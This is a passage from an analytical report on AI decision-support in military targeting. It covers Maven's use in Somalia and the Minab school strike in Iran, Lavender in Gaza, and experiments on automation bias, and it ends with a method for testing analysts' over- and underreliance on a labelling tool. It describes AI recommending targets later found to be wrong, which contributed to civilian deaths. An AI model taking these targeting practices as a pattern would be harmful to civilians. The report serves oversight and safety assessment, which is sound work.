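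Using one model everywhere also creates the risk that a faulty update will make every unit's detector miss the same vehicle at once, whereas two analysts may make different mistakes on the same day. Koopman and Widen warn that such common failures can undermine forecasts that assume errors are independent. Good average results in the year before the update would offer little protection.

A team also can't easily rule out rare errors by waiting for them to happen. It can test more directly by showing analysts and the tool many images of buses. If they mistake none of 300 for a military vehicle, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. But in a region where 1,000 buses appear in the tiles each day, a rate just below 1 per cent would still mean almost ten false reports a day.

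## What operations have shown about error and civilian harm

Trials cannot reproduce the deception, fear and haste of war, so it also matters how decision-support AI has performed in real operations. The fullest public evidence comes from US strikes in Somalia, Israel's war in Gaza and the US campaign against Iran in 2026. Neither the US nor the Israeli military appears to have published how often its AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong people. Most of what outsiders know comes from casualty monitors and from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

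### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis of Somalia appeared in November 2026 in The Intercept and on the website of Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the US military introduced Maven's computer vision that month at Baledogle, an airbase that housed American special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the last row of the table is calculated.

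| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

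The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker than it looks. One in seven of the earlier 64 strikes means that only about nine harmed civilians. If about 32 of the later 153 did, chance alone would produce a difference in rates that large about one time in four. Chance is unlikely to explain why the number of strikes more than doubled, but Maven is only one of several possible causes.

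Shabibi names other changes, any of which could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement that commanders there have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an Arab journalists' investigation of 884 air operations, which also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes. The investigation found that night attacks produced the largest share of casualties, so a shift in the time of day could also affect a before-and-after comparison.

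Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. An assessor who looked only at deaths per strike could therefore miss part of the AI's effect.

The casualty counts also have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that US forces confirmed. Shabibi's figures for two periods, which together cover four years, total 104, so his analysis presumably includes incidents with weaker evidence.

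The official count is far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 airstrike. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. Shabibi's article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its quoted reply does not address the Somali figures.

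Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's first detection models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. If officials chose Somalia partly because mistakes there would attract less attention, the people living there bore much of the risk of testing the software.

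A correct detection can also lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. But a survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

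That vehicle would count as a correct detection in the software's accuracy figures. Those figures do not cover the fatal mistake, which was to conclude that the occupants were a threat. If Barakat's account is right, the people in the vehicle might have been safer if the detector had been less sensitive. An assessor who credits a tool with finding more vehicles therefore needs to ask what commanders do about the additional ones.

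### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known allegations of cursory review concern Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people for suspected links to armed groups. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. Early in the war, staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list.

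The 10 per cent error rate is the share of marked people whom the checkers judged to have no link to Hamas. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people named would have been wrongly marked. But the officers said the total changed with the threshold for marking someone, and a lower threshold would probably raise the error rate. The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as a link, and someone with a link to Hamas is not necessarily a fighter.

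One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. According to the magazine's sources, the usual check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women. This would catch some errors, but it would miss a policeman whose calls resembled a fighter's or a man who shared a fighter's name. The officers described both kinds of mistake. If their account of the review is accurate, it would have left most of the 10 per cent uncorrected.

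The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Analysts could have been required to examine every target and still have spent 20 seconds on each.

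Later accounts have not settled what happened. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected commanders' choices. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said its forces followed the law. If the Times report is right, many civilians could have died in strikes where the system had identified the intended target correctly.

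Target production also sped up. Tech Brew cites a former Israeli chief of staff who said that one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. Nobody outside the military appears to have audited Lavender's errors or timed its reviewers, so an assessor can use the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second review time as worst-case assumptions, but not as measurements.

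### AI in the campaign against Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said publicly that his forces were using AI in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. In a video statement quoted by Newswav, he said these tools sift data in seconds and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that, before that final decision, Maven classified targets and recommended weapons, while Anthropic's Claude ranked the targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A commander who reads a ready-made justification is in a different position from one who asks a lawyer an open question. Congress had trouble finding out how this worked, and NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is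 Being Used* reported that even the leaders of the responsible committee did not know.

The army targeter described earlier, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", may not have been working on this war. GZERO Media, which relays the story from Manson, does not say when or where it happened, or how many of the accepted targets were wrong. Manson also says the US military knows that AI can be biased or sycophantic, or can make things up, and does not yet have sufficient fixes.

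### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other reported death tolls range from 157 to more than 170.

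The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by about 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website. Anyone who looked at recent images or searched the internet could have learned that it was a school.

What is known about how the site became a target comes mainly from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told reporters that the military's records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the list. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took several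 minutes in Maven.

One intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged the remarks in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This seems to conflict with the commercial images, which show signs of a school by 2018. Perhaps the officials' images were older than reported, or they contained signs of the school that nobody recognised.

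Some people at Centcom also expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are true, each side relied on the other to check the data. Staff would then have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, a kind of overreliance that a detector's error rate does not measure.

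The investigation also looked at checks outside the software. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

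Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If the reports are correct, the main failure was in how people responded to those warnings.

United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the investigators' report is not binding. Their conclusion is about the duty to verify, which applies whether or not a military uses AI.

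| Claim about Minab | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The site had been a school for years | Satellite images and the school's website | Documented |
| US missiles hit it | UN investigators and unnamed US officials | Well supported, though the US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| US records still listed it as a military site | Unnamed officials, in several news reports | Probable, but not officially confirmed |
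| It was among the targets that came out of Maven as recommended | Unnamed officials | Reported, with no public record of the software's output |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials | Reported; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Press reports | Unconfirmed |
| The AI mistook a school for a military building | None made public | Not established |

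As with Maven's staffing figure, many of the reports come from the same source. The Hindustan Times and The Free Press Journal both credit their accounts of it to a single Bloomberg report.

The full findings remain unpublished. The officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon described it as ongoing. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the US elections. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of completion, but this leaves room for delay if the Pentagon decides when it is complete. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that AI's role was still unresolved on 23 October. The retired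 general David Petraeus said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this would not establish how much the software had influenced it.

On present evidence, the false classification came from records that people kept, and the same records could have led to the same strike without any AI. Maven may still have contributed by moving the site quickly onto a list of recommended targets and by giving staff the false impression that it had been checked. How much either mattered is unknown.

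### The case that AI could reduce civilian harm

Supporters of military AI draw the opposite lesson from Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blame the people who compiled and maintained the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school.

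According to the experts he interviewed, the military already had software for comparing images. But reviewers would normally request a comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. A reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to ask. If the software ran the comparison on every target by default, it would not depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious first.

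After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and mark inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these had already caught some anomalies. This is the most concrete evidence for the supporters' case, and it is promising, but it comes from one unnamed person. The account also omits how many anomalies the functions caught, how many alerts were false, and whether commanders removed any targets as a result.

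Senior figures make the broader argument from experience. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that advanced AI can sift large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. Joseph Votel, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people can. Neither offered casualty figures in support.

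People also make deadly mistakes that no one attributes to AI. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after US forces misidentified the target. A tool that prevented a few such mistakes could be worth considerable inconvenience and expense.

Some performance data does suggest high error rates. Military Times reports that Maven can correctly identify objects about 60 per cent of the time, a figure Tech Brew attributes to US military testing as of 2024. It combines different kinds of error and may be out of date. It also has little bearing on Minab, where the building was on a list before the attack and nobody needed software to find it. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. He too thought the AI was not the main problem at Minab.

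Faster analysis can protect civilians if staff use the saved time for checking. If it takes half an hour to compare a target's current image with an older one and search for public information about the site, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. This would have added little to the effort of the opening attack on Iran, especially for fixed sites that planners had known about for years. But the officials' account suggests that commanders used much of the speed to prepare more strikes in less time.

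Dan Summers made a similar argument in War on the Rocks in October 2026. He thinks Western militaries cannot keep their present form of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree which judgements must stay with people, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. His proposal is reasonable, but he does not report a case where it has worked.

### The missing comparison

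To find out whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm, an analyst would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not. The US military keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes secret, and it may not always know which strikes Maven assisted. In February 2024, an American strike at al-Qaim in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* recounts that an official said Maven's algorithms had helped select targets for the 85 strikes that night. The military later said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed him.

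A simple list of AI-assisted and other strikes could still mislead, as these invented figures show.

| | AI-assisted strikes | Of these, strikes that harmed civilians | Strikes without AI | Of these, strikes that harmed civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In towns | 80 | 20 (25 per cent) | 20 | 6 (30 per cent) |
| In open country | 20 | 1 (5 per cent) | 80 | 8 (10 per cent) |
| **All** | **100** | **21 (21 per cent)** | **100** | **14 (14 per cent)** |

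The AI-assisted strikes harmed civilians less often than unassisted strikes, both in towns and in open country. Their overall rate of harm was higher only because commanders used the AI mostly in towns, where strikes were more likely to harm civilians. A different pattern of use could make a harmful system look safe. A fair comparison would have to account for location, time of day, type of target and the rules in force.

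Comparing strikes made with and without AI is also becoming harder. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System. Soon there may be few American strikes without AI, and strikes from before Maven took place under different rules and in different wars.

Casualty records also omit cancelled attacks. If an analyst uses AI to discover that a supposed barracks is a school, and the commander drops it from the target list, monitoring groups will not count the deaths avoided. The military could record such cancellations itself, but it would also need to record the strikes that took place only because the software found a target. A system that halved the harm per strike but tripled the number of strikes would still increase civilian harm by half.

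## Testing whether people rely on the system too much or too little

Researchers can test whether advice changes people's decisions by asking for a judgement before and after the advice arrives, or by varying the advice that different people see. They cannot tell from approval records whether a mistaken recommendation changed a commander's mind or the commander would have made the same mistake alone. The results of the few such experiments on military decisions seem to conflict. Some participants followed bad advice from AI, some trusted AI less than they trusted a human analyst, and some ignored it.

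### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of a military aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones. In the harder rounds, they had less time and could see less of the aircraft.

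After each answer, a supposed team member gave advice, and participants could change their answer or keep it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

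Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right about half the time, it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds. Assuming that hardly anyone changed an answer the advice agreed with, participants changed their answer in nearly half of all disagreements.

People with the least AI background changed their answer on an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to algorithms among beginners, automation bias among people who know a little, and better calibration among those who know a lot.

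Switching rates alone cannot establish whether people rely on the system too much or too little, because changing an answer to follow advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants who switched 16 per cent of the time may have rejected good advice along with the bad. Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence, from people who had done poorly during practice. When these people switched on an algorithm's advice, about 50 per cent of the changes were improvements among those with little AI background, and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. These figures still leave out everyone who kept their first answer.

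The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, on a question with two possible answers. People at that level lose little by taking advice that is right half the time, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a trained analyst would behave.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

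| | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Rounds in the analysis | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to match wrong advice, as a share of these rounds | 9.0 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Switched to match wrong advice, predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of these rounds | 45.1 per cent | 44.4 per cent |

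An assessor should use the predicted rates of 18.2 and 8.3 per cent rather than 9.0 and 3.9, because the lower rates include rounds where the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The predicted rates also adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. Even so, the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

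Kahn and colleagues call the result in the last row of the table algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The number of rounds casts doubt on this conclusion, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed the cadet's existing answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, one would expect about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis has 516.

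The AI gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. If they were right as often as during practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of those 229 rounds and had nothing to reject. That would leave about 30 rejections, roughly as many as the 29 rounds in which a cadet accepted a correction. The cadets may have rejected good advice in about half the cases where it could have helped them. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the result depends heavily on whether researchers count every kept answer as a rejection.

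The adviser's description also influenced the cadets. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and whether it was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-founded confidence. Relying more on tested advisers would be sensible if the labels were accurate, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others.

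Military education may explain why cadets followed less bad advice, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and had less exposure to AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested. The experiment could not measure errors of omission because nobody had a chance to act when the adviser stayed silent.

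### Decisions to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

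In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he ran with colleagues in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits. He reports the direction of the gap but not its size, so a team cannot take an error rate from it.

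Comparing human and machine sources also does not show how often people accept bad recommendations. In a hypothetical example, officers see 100 strike proposals that they should refuse. They approve 60 when a colleague makes the proposals and 45 when software does. These officers are averse to AI, yet they still approve 45 of its proposals that they should refuse. To detect overreliance, researchers need cases with a known right answer.

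The Australian Army funded an experiment that had such answers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

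Some clips had correct on-screen labels like those an object-recognition system produces, some had incorrect labels, and the rest had none. Dobos and colleagues also varied the stranger's clothing or gender and the sharpness of the picture.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision. In one of the two series of clips, what the stranger carried mattered far more than the labels. If the published coefficients for that series' sharper clips come from an ordinary logit model, which is standard for such experiments, trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when he had a camera. They would then have shot most of the strangers holding cameras, and even a correct label did not noticeably help.

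With a sample of only 81 people, the lack of significance does not rule out an effect. For the same clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, with a standard error of 0.21, so a correct label could plausibly have raised the odds of a right decision by about half or cut them by about a third. In the other series, trainees were already right about 95 per cent of the time, so good labels had little room to improve their decisions.

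Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on their own eyes because they could see the stranger directly. The researchers had also warned the trainees beforehand that the labels might be wrong. An army that introduced a product with an enthusiastic demonstration might get a different result.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments measured different things, which accounts for some of the apparent conflict.

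| Participants | What counted as relying on the AI | What participants could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public in nine countries | Changing an answer after advice, right or wrong | The aircraft's features, some of them hidden |
| West Point cadets | Changing an answer to match wrong advice | Enough features to find the right answer |
| Israeli personnel | Approving strikes as readily on the system's information as on a human officer's | The details supplied with the recommendation |
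| Australian trainee officers | Deciding differently when labels appeared | The stranger and the object, on video |

Differences in stakes probably explain some of the rest. The Israeli study is the best evidence, because aversion grew with expected collateral damage among similar people using the same system. Misidentifying an aircraft in a quiz only meant getting a question wrong, while approving a strike in the Israeli scenarios meant accepting that civilians might die, which gave participants a reason to hesitate over information they could not examine.

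People are also less likely to defer when they are good at the task. In the nine-country study, participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Skill may explain part of the gap between the cadets and the public, but it cannot explain all of it, because the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

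Evidence on how time pressure affects reliance is limited. Horowitz and Kahn cut the time limit from ten seconds to seven in the harder rounds, and participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the rise may have had nothing to do with time. The rise was slightly larger for human advice, at about 4 points, which suggests that people who are unsure rely on whatever help they have.

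Ten rounds or twelve clips with an adviser were too few for any participant to form a habit or develop the trust in machines that builds up over months. Advice that is wrong half the time also gives people good reason to keep checking it, whereas Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to consistently accurate systems.

People's reliance on a system also depends on whether they can see its errors. The Australian trainees could compare the label "rifle" with the object in the stranger's hand, but an analyst who reads that a telephone belongs to a militia member has nothing similar to look at. If she never learns which reports were wrong, she cannot adjust her trust in the system.

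Experiments with invented scenarios can overstate or understate how careful people are. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's post asked whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. The personnel could also refuse a strike without having to explain it to a superior or worry that a missile crew would escape. Participants may therefore be more cautious than they would be at work. But nobody dies if they approve a strike carelessly, so some may take less care than they would in a war.

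### Does aversion rule out automation bias in a busy operations room?

Shereshevsky has good reason to criticise legal and ethical writing that treats deference to machines as a fact of human nature. In experiments with three groups of military participants, none of the groups simply followed the software's suggestions. The Israeli result deserves particular weight because the sample was large and the system resembled one in use. Wartime accounts of very short reviews cannot settle whether people defer to these systems, because those accounts remain disputed, as the previous section described.

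But evidence of aversion in a calm setting does not show that a targeting cell is safe from automation bias. The same person can be prone to both, depending on the case. An officer might hesitate over an AI-recommended strike on an apartment block, then an hour later approve with little checking a strike on the fortieth vehicle on an empty road. Even if that vehicle belonged to a farmer, an average over both decisions could hide the over-reliance.

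Even low error rates also matter when a unit makes many decisions. Suppose a unit made the 1,000 decisions an hour that American army leaders hope for, and 5 per cent of the recommendations were wrong (an invented figure). If staff accepted wrong advice as rarely as the West Point cadets did, they would accept about four wrong recommendations an hour. At the public's rate, they would accept about nine.

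Shereshevsky considers speed and scale a greater danger than bias. A modest reluctance to approve the system's targets would do little to offset an increase in target production like that reported from Gaza, even if every target were lawful.

Trained people have also relied too much on automation in live operations. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faults in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine army and navy air-defence incidents and conclude that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Accident investigations don't show how often crews make such errors, but they do show that training doesn't always prevent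 them.

Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and the practice in those Patriot units points to this cause. No survey of individuals would detect it, because an operator who follows such a procedure shows no psychological bias. The crew still relies on the system too much, so an assessor needs to test the crew with its real procedures.

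The experiments therefore refute the claim that soldiers always defer to machines, but they do not establish how often a tired crew accepts a wrong recommendation from a system that is usually right. A team assessing a particular tool can answer that question for its tool much more easily than a researcher can answer it for all armed forces.

### How to test one system

Suppose the supplier of the hypothetical imagery tool adds a feature that labels each vehicle "military" or "civilian". The team wants to know what analysts do when the label is wrong, and what they do when it is right but they disagree with it.

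The team needs images whose true content it knows from a more reliable source than the tool, such as a later ground inspection. It also needs enough wrong labels. If the tool mislabels 5 per cent of vehicles, an ordinary set of 1,000 vehicles would include only about 50 wrong labels. The team can add more images that the tool has mislabelled until, say, 20 per cent of the labels are wrong.

Seeding errors can make the test underestimate overreliance, because analysts who notice that the tool keeps failing will become more suspicious than they would be at work. One remedy is to start with a long run of mostly correct labels and put more of the errors late in the shift, after analysts have had time to get used to accepting the labels.

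The seeded errors should be mistakes that the tool really makes. If the team reverses labels at random, some will be absurd, and analysts will seem more alert than they are because those errors are easy to reject. The test must also run on a closed copy of the system, because a planted missile launcher that leaked onto a live map could get someone killed.

For each vehicle, the analyst looks at the unlabelled image and records "military" or "civilian", along with how sure she is. The label then appears, and she gives a final answer. The team can calculate two rates from these records:

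Overreliance rate = right first answers changed to match a wrong label ÷ all right first answers followed by a wrong label

Underreliance rate = wrong first answers kept despite a right label ÷ all wrong first answers followed by a right label

Both rates use only cases in which the analyst and the label disagreed, because cases in which they already agreed don't show whether she would have followed the label. This avoids the problem with the West Point figure for aversion.

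People sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice. Horowitz and Kahn did not let participants revise their answers in rounds without advice, so their experiment does not measure how often this happens. A better test would show analysts some images a second time with no label. If they change 5 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones, the team should not blame the label for the same rate of such changes when analysts do see one.

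Asking people for a first answer may itself change their behaviour, because they may defend a choice they have already made. The team should therefore have a second group see each image and its label together, as they normally would in daily work, without recording a first answer. A third group should see no labels, and all three groups should work on the same images. If the second group makes many more errors than the third on vehicles the system labelled wrongly, the labels are misleading people.

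Testing for errors of omission requires separate images. For example, a tile might contain two military vehicles, only one of which the tool has marked. The team can show this tile to one group of analysts and the same tile without markings to another, then compare how often each group finds the second vehicle. If the group that sees the marking finds it less often, the tool is drawing attention away from the rest of the image.

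Logging what analysts open before answering is also useful, because the same wrong answer can come from different problems. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which users follow a system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. For example, if a field report says that a vehicle is a school bus, an analyst who answers "military" without opening the report has a different problem from one who reads it and still gives that answer.

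The team should test the people who will use the tool, over full shifts, first at normal pace and then at the pace of the busiest hour. It should repeat the test after several months of use, because the first result describes people who are still new to the tool. It also needs to keep individual results from the analysts' supervisors, because analysts who think their careers depend on the score will check every image far more carefully than usual.

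### What an agreement rate hides

The next table shows invented results from 20 analysts who each judged 50 vehicles. The label was right for 800 of the 1,000 judgements and wrong for 200.

| Label | Analyst's first answer | Cases | Final answer matches the label | Final answer differs from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 640 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | 64 | 96 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 56 | 104 |
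| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **800** | **200** |

Analysts accepted 96 wrong labels and rejected 96 correct ones. Because the two kinds of error were equal in number, analysts ended up agreeing with the label 80 per cent of the time, the same rate at which the label was right. A manager who saw only these percentages could easily conclude that analysts had accepted the correct labels and rejected the wrong ones.

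The overreliance rate was 35 per cent (56 out of 160), and the underreliance rate was 60 per cent (96 out of 160). The analysts were right 800 times before they saw the labels and 808 times afterwards, so the new feature barely helped. If they had always known when to trust the label, they would have been right 960 times.

The two rates also call for different responses. A warning to be more sceptical might reduce the 56 spoiled answers but could increase the 96 missed corrections. A manager who saw only the agreement rate would have no reason to do anything.

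In the last row, the analyst's answer and the label were wrong in the same way 40 times. These cases count as final errors, but they don't show that the label changed anyone's answer. The label may still do harm by making analysts more certain, which the team can check from the confidence ratings. An analyst who was "fairly sure" that a bus was military and became "certain" after seeing the label will probably write a firmer report.

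With 160 opportunities for overreliance and a measured rate of 35 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 42 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because only 20 people made the judgements. If three or four of them accounted for most of the spoiled answers, the average would not describe any of the 20 well. A team with time for only a few dozen images can discover that a problem exists, but it should not give an approver a precise rate.

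The direction of each error also matters. Suppose that 42 of the 56 spoiled answers misidentified civilian vehicles as military, and 14 did the reverse. The first kind of error could put drivers and passengers at risk of attack, while the second could leave launchers free to fire on friendly troops. The assessment should report the two error rates separately and use the measured rates to estimate residual risk.

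## Calibrating trust through design, procedure and training

Calibrating trust means reducing both overreliance and underreliance, so that people rely on the system more where it is more often right.

### What calibration means

A system's confidence figures are well calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the outputs shown at 80 per cent confidence should be correct. A person's trust is well calibrated if how readily she accepts the system's outputs matches its actual reliability, whatever figure appears on the screen.

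The hypothetical imagery tool raises 244 flags a day, of which 45 are correct. Suppose it sorts the flags into three groups, and two suppliers offer different displays for the same groups.

| Flags in the group | Correct flags | Share correct | Well-calibrated display | Badly calibrated display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 50 | 15 | 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 80 per cent |
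| 154 | 6 | 4 per cent | 4 per cent | 60 per cent |

An analyst who believed the second display would expect about 170 vehicles among the day's flags. Its figures are 51 percentage points too high on average, weighting each group by its number of flags. Researchers call this average gap the expected calibration error.

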